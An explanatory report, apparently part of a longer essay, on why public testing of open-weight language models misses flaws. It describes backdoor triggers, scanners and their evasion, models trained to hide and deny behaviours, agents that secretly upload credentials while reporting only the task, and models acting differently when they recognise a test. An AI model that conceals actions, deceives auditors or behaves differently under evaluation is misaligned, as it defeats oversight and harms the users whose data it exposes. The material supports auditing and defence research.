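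The models in the table are also among the best known. Three of the eight rows are about R1, which by March 2026 was the most liked model on Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reported that month that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, received 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. Automated systems inflate the counts for small models, so downloads are only a rough guide to how many people look at a model.

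The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports more extreme figures for the summer of 2026, with 85.6% of models below 200 lifetime downloads and 1.5% of repositories receiving 99.2% of downloads. The two sources probably count differently, since new models alone would not explain the gap. The number of model repositories grew from 2.43 million in January to 2.96 million in August, which would raise Hugging Face's figure only to about 59% even if every new one had fewer than 200 downloads. By either count, most models have almost no users who could notice a flaw.

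Attention is also brief. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected data on 1,122,334 models uploaded to Hugging Face up to December 2024. Only 8.5% had received a comment or proposed change. On average, models attracted about two participants and activity lasted 43 days, even counting bots and stray late comments. Many comments came from people having trouble running the model. When a new model came out, discussion moved to it, and the largest communities declined most steeply.

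Half of the flaws in the table became public after day 43. The people who found them worked outside the discussion pages, so the end of discussion didn't stop them. But most ordinary users, on whom chance discoveries depend, had moved on by then.

Professional testers also test the popular and powerful models. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its cyber tests because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight models in that field. This is a sensible use of a small staff, since the most capable models could do the most damage, but it leaves the testing of weaker models to others.

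*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) looked for exploitable files in the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 model repositories, or about 0.7%. It reports that this sample size gives 98% confidence with a 2% margin of error, but those figures would apply only to a random sample. A sample of the most popular repositories can't show how safe the other 99.3% are, and an attacker might well prefer to upload files where nobody audits them.

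The neglected models include many altered copies. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Tests of the original Qwen models can reveal flaws that the copies inherited, but not flaws introduced when a copy was altered or compressed. A university laboratory happened to compare a rounded version of Perplexity's R1 1776 with the unrounded one and found that censorship had returned in the rounded version.

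### Heartbleed, xz and the many eyes of open source

In the 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote the best-known argument for open-source software: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Microsoft made a similar claim about AI in its letter supporting open-weight models.

Researchers have tested the idea on software, with mixed results. Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams (2009) studied the Linux kernel in a Red Hat release and found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to contain a vulnerability than files changed by fewer. Complicated and important files attract more developers, and those who change a file aren't necessarily reviewing it, so this doesn't refute Raymond. But it does show that having many developers work on a file doesn't guarantee its safety. Nikolaos Alexopoulos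 and colleagues (2022) estimated that a vulnerability stays in large open-source projects for about four years on average, with project averages ranging from roughly two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to seven in OpenSSL.

The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. OpenSSL's developers released the faulty version in March 2012. Servers running it failed to check whether a short test message was as long as the sender claimed, so an attacker could make a server send back up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. A Google researcher and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the bug independently, and it became public in April 2014. Anyone could have read the faulty code for just over two years, but very few people were looking. OpenSSL had only a handful of developers and almost no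 money.

xz Utils is a compression program that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of its maintainer, then put a backdoor into a version released on 24 February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins to his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release and before the backdoor had reached most people's systems.

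Outside researchers have found flaws in models about as quickly as in software, and in several cases much faster. But most of the flaws in the table are faults in visible behaviour, while Heartbleed did nothing unusual until an attacker sent a malformed message. R1's insecure code and planted backdoors are more like Heartbleed, and public testing has found such flaws slowly or not at all.

Like Cohere, Freund first noticed a program doing something odd during unrelated work. Freund could then trace the delay to particular instructions, and other engineers could read those instructions and agree within days that someone had planted them. Jia Tan had hidden part of the code in compressed test files, which made this harder but not impossible. Cohere could publish the exact tokens that led to Qwen's upload command, but no one could point to the weights responsible and work out their purpose by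 reading them. Choksi and colleagues likewise note that readers can work out from source code roughly how software was developed, while weights are "not clearly legible".

A model's training data is its nearest equivalent to source code. Because OLMo's training data is public, Land and Bartolo could show why particular tokens were badly trained. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

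OpenSSL's developers keep improving the same code for decades, so someone who finds an old bug today helps everyone who will use the next version. Developers rarely update a published AI model, however. Choksi and colleagues compare the result to an open-source project whose members all leave for a rival version every 50 days. An outsider who takes a year to find a flaw will often be describing a model that most people have stopped discussing, though companies may still be running it in their products.

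### What followed each finding

LMArena responded fastest. Willison quotes it as promising new policies on 8 April 2025, three days after Llama 4's release. LMArena owned the leaderboard and could change the rules itself. OpenAI could likewise fix anomalous tokens in ChatGPT, but not in downloaded copies of GPT-2.

Webster guessed that people would reproduce R1 without its restrictions "in a week or so". About three weeks after his post, Perplexity released R1 1776, which it made by retraining R1 to address the refusals rather than building a similar model from scratch. The refusals were political, which probably encouraged the release, since an American search company could advertise the repair.

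Nobody had the same incentive to repair R1's code. DeepSeek had released several newer models by the time CrowdStrike published, and CrowdStrike advised companies to test AI agents thoroughly in the setting where they would use them. Cohere didn't give users of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a repair either, and the practical remedy was to restrict the agent's network connections.

Z.ai delayed its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks for extra safety testing, but it isn't clear whether CAISI's report was the reason. The measurement of memorised books has mattered mainly to lawyers.

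## Flaws that public testing is poorly placed to find

Controlled studies can show what public testing misses, because the researchers plant a hidden behaviour themselves and count how often an audit or scanner finds it. These studies and simple probability suggest that several kinds of flaw could stay in a popular model for years.

### Rare triggers

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of the prompts people send it, and a tester draws *n* prompts at random. Each prompt has a chance of 1 − *p* of getting a normal answer, so if the prompts are independent, the chance that the tester sees nothing wrong is:

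(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a trigger appears in one prompt in a billion, a test of 30,000 prompts, about the size of CrowdStrike's test of R1, has roughly a 0.003% chance of finding it.

The same formula shows how much a clean result is worth. The tester can look for the value of *p* at which *n* clean answers in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

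For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 30,000 random tests with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. A service that answers ten million prompts a day could pass this test and still fail up to 1,000 times a day. To have a 95% chance of hitting the one-in-a-billion trigger, the tester would need three billion prompts, which would cost $3 million at a tenth of a cent each.

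Users of a popular model may well send three billion prompts in total, but the person who hits the trigger also has to notice that something is wrong and report it.

The value of *p* also depends on the prompts, so it can change while the model stays the same. If a particular year triggers a backdoor, *p* is zero until that year arrives and close to one afterwards. No number of earlier tests will find the backdoor unless the tester changes the date given to the model.

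### When a directed search does better

Testers don't have to draw prompts at random, as the searches for anomalous tokens and for the Game of Life trigger showed. A directed search is more likely than random prompting to find a trigger if the trigger leaves some trace in the weights, or if similar inputs also set off the behavior.

Bullwinkel and colleagues built their scanner on traces of this kind. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor. The scanner gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples its continuation under 510 different settings. It collects the strings that recur in the output and scores each as a possible trigger. A string scores well if attention to it from the rest of the prompt is weak, if it makes the output much more predictable, and if it changes the reply a lot. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten best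 candidates sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The detection method found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and five of six that made it write insecure code. The exact trigger often wasn't needed. In the smallest model, a 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20% by the formula above. Hugging Face has almost three million model repositories, so even at a rate of 1%, the scanner would wrongly flag nearly 30,000 of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, and the largest had 14 billion weights.

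In its announcement, Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, may miss other types, and hasn't been tried on models that handle images. According to the paper, an attacker could also train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger. The scanner's last step uses one score for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, so detecting a backdoor that slightly altered medical advice would require a new score.

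The scanner also depends on memorisation, which may vary between backdoors. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*) tested the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the examples.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues are more pessimistic, and argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. Ordinary models also change their behaviour in response to particular phrases, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any unusual response to any phrase would turn up countless harmless cases like this.

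Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers, using their knowledge of the backdoor's purpose. Two methods that adjust a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third, which measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights involved in refusal, recovered it 42% of the time. Trying thousands of tokens one by one usually found single-token triggers, but it also found many other tokens that worked, because planting the backdoor had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. They conclude that it is easy to tell that something about these models is "weird" but hard to identify the trigger. Evidence that a model is abnormal may be enough for a site deciding whether to host it.

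All these searches look for a piece of text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or further training of the model. A backdoor triggered by further training would stay inactive in every test of the published weights and activate only when a company adapted the model to its own needs.

### Behaviour that a model denies

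Testers often ask a model about itself, as Rager and Bau did when they got R1 to list the topics it avoids. To find out how well audits work on models that conceal something, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published 56 models in February 2026 (*AuditBench*). Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour.

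The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a model at some length and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing the text | 58.0% |
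| Chat, plus messages the model writes in the user's place, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus replies whose opening words are already written, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper mattered because the auditor rarely used the tools well by itself. The auditor never called the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Altering the activations worsened the results because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

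Tools that read or alter activations did worse overall than the best prompting tools, which seems to make the weights less valuable. But the three best tools require control over the exact text that goes into the model, which many hosted chat services don't offer.

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They taught some models the behaviour with documents describing it and others with conversations demonstrating it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to suppress confessions. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker suppression, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger suppression. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models a real model with hidden behaviour would resemble.

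Members of the public testing a new release would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because the auditor knew there was a behaviour to find and had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour trained narrowly into a model may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually. But a stronger model or a skilled person might do better than Haiku. In an earlier exercise that the paper cites, three of four human teams found a hidden objective.

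### Exposing a tendency by training it

A method from November 2026 avoids having to find the right prompt. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model with a hidden tendency should learn to show it openly more easily than a model without one. They train the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only a small, randomly chosen fraction *f* of the trainable weights change. They then compare the result with a copy in which all the trainable weights could change:

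recovered share = (behaviour score after training fraction *f*) ÷ (behaviour score after training everything)

Models with the tendency learn the behaviour more than other models do only when *f* is in a middle range, usually 3 to 25%. Below that range the model learns nothing, and above it every model learns the behaviour.

The researchers first tried this on five small models that misbehaved only when their system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. Limited training distinguished these models from clean ones, but ten standard attacks, which wrote some of the model's words for it or gave it a different persona, did not. Limited training also separated seven *AuditBench* models from the Qwen model they were built on, though the team had chosen ones that showed their behaviour clearly. The training examples only had to be related to the behaviour. For a model sceptical of AI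 legislation, they dismissed companies' internal safety checks.

The researchers used Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to test a behaviour they hadn't planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that led the model to falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights changing, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

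The method requires examples of the suspected behaviour, so it can't find a flaw that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't identify the situation that triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it gives false alarms or misses a real tendency, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. However, it needs little compute, and all the experiments in the paper took about 541 hours on a single data-centre chip. The method is well suited to open-weight models because the tester needs to control which weights change.

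### Actions that the answer never mentions

An agent can do the job it was given, do something else as well, and report only the job. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested whether anyone would notice. They made agents from two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion weights, that worked normally until the date in the system prompt reached 2026. After that, the agents did what the user asked and also issued a command to upload the user's login credentials. (The destination didn't exist.)

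The hidden command appeared in response to at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger date. With sampling randomness turned off, none of the answers mentioned it. The original Qwen model mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time when the researchers showed it the same command and its result.

The team ran 18 standard benchmarks covering knowledge, coding, tool use and safety. The backdoored agents scored much like a copy trained the same way without the hidden command, even on the four benchmarks that measured safety and factual accuracy. Benchmarks average a model's behaviour over ordinary questions, and the backdoored agents behaved normally on those.

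A program that checked each command before the agent ran it did much better. Its classifier had 66 million weights, which is small by current standards, and took about four milliseconds per command. It caught every planted upload, though none of them were in its training data, but it also flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. The team then had a small language model read the conversation and decide whether the most suspicious commands fitted the user's request. This cut false alarms to 1.73% while still catching every upload, and took an average of about half a second per command. At that rate, an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would still cause about 17 false alarms.

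The monitor detected 100% of the malicious commands, but every one was the same upload in a different conversation. The result shows that the monitor was consistent, but not how well it would detect other kinds of theft. The study also used only one trigger and one family of models.

Testers who have the weights can also raise the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. At the highest setting, the backdoored agents issued the hidden command on 2 to 4% of prompts without the trigger date, while the clean copy never did so in 12,000 attempts. At a rate of 3%, by the rule of 3/*n*, about 100 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing the command. But the researchers recognised it because they had planted it, and other testers would have to pick it out from any other odd commands a model produces at that setting.

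Cohere's test environment recorded commands, which is how Cohere noticed the upload that Qwen3.8 attempted. Most people who try a new model at home read only its answers, so they would probably miss an attempt like this.

### Models that recognise a test

Any test of behaviour assumes that the model would act the same way outside the test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption by showing transcripts of conversations to 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion weights and asking whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rank a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a real one, so 0.5 is chance. Twenty-four models beat chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

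Much of this ability came from recognising the format. Benchmark questions tend to look alike, with multiple-choice options and tidy instructions. On prompts whose format did not reveal the answer, the best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. The team gave 35 of the models harmful requests with various framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain versions, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. The drop under grading fits the worry that models behave better when tested, and Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks overstate safety. But since compliance also fell when the situation was described as real, the models may have become more careful whenever a prompt stressed that the answer mattered.

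Other results are also mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open-weight models it examined, from four families, internally distinguish tests from real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models sometimes wrote that they were being tested, with little effect on what they did next. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. There is good evidence that the open-weight models tested so far recognise some tests, but only weak evidence that this makes them look much safer than they are.

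Public weights offer a partial remedy. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its activations during a test, it behaved as it did with real users.

### Long conversations, missing records and small biases

Some flaws take longer to find than the time most testers give a model. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses what looks like emotional distress, but only after several exchanges, so a test of single questions would miss it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor summaries of longer automated conversations. When a model's flaw was deferring to users who are wrong, the auditor identified it in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 with ordinary chat alone. Overall, though, it did slightly worse with the summaries, because it relied on them and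 stopped exploring.

Some flaws are also expensive to find. The search that found Qwen3.6's false claims about running code tried a large number of prompts, keeping and varying those that came closest to producing odd behaviour. A company that hosts its model can get similar coverage from its customers' conversations, but nobody has a complete record of conversations with a downloaded model.

Without such records, small biases are very hard to detect. Suppose a model that should recommend two equally good products equally often picks one of them 52% of the time. Each answer would look reasonable on its own, and a tester would need about 4,900 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 95% confidence level. Anyone with the weights can generate that many answers overnight, but they would first have to suspect a bias between those products. Across ten million users, the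 same bias would shift about 200,000 recommendations. Generating more text wouldn't reveal harms that develop in people, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, so researchers would have to follow the users to find them.

Testers also often lack the training data and a clean original of the model to compare against. An attacker who did publish the training data could first delete the files that would reveal the backdoor. In *SilentCall*, comparing weights separated backdoored agents from clean ones, but only when the comparison used a clean copy trained in the same way, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

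Haselhorst and colleagues replace the clean original with any public model they assume to be clean, even one from a different family. They train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, so it learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

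For eight backdoored models, prompts related to the trigger rose towards the top of the list far more often than expected by chance. One model was meant to react only to people obsessed with Harry Potter, and its activations diverged very strongly on such prompts. A backdoor that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a policy position stood out much less. The test set also has to include something close to the trigger. The researchers added a few such groups of prompts to theirs, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable for a topic like Harry Potter, but less so for a trigger that is a random string of characters.

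### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no scanner can certify every model as free of backdoors, however much these methods improve. They considered a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company can plant a backdoor that lets it change how the classifier sorts any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable in the sense that no program that runs in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored classifier from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing.

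Their broadest result concerns testers who can only send inputs and read outputs, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that it applies to any model. The proof uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If a backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, a tester without the key has essentially no chance of triggering it. At a common level of security, a random guess succeeds about once in 2^128 attempts, so no practical number of prompts is likely to find the backdoor. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

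Results in which the tester can inspect the weights are more relevant to open-weight models, but they cover much simpler models. One is a type called random Fourier features, and the proof for it assumes that no practical program can solve a particular problem of finding hidden structure in noisy data. The other is a network with a single layer of random weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) explains that the proof for this network relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of a dataset's many variables. Under that assumption, even the training data doesn't help the tester.

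*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs depend heavily on these simple designs. The tester knows which random distribution the clean weights come from, so "clean" has an exact definition, and the backdoor's effect doesn't have to pass through further layers. A chat model has dozens of layers, and its weights come from long training. The 2022 paper left open whether anyone could hide a backdoor this well in such a model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* extends the result to language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that is still too demanding to be practical.

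The proofs therefore don't show that Qwen3.8 or DeepSeek-R1 could contain a backdoor that nobody can find. The planted backdoors in the studies above came from ordinary training, and most left traces. But the 2022 results do rule out any general method for guaranteeing that a model has no backdoor, if their assumptions hold. A clean scan shows only that the model lacks the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect.

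Even a perfectly hidden backdoor has to act to cause harm, so a monitor can still block an agent from stealing a file. A backdoor that changes the content of an answer is harder to stop this way, because someone would need an independent way to know what the answer should have been.
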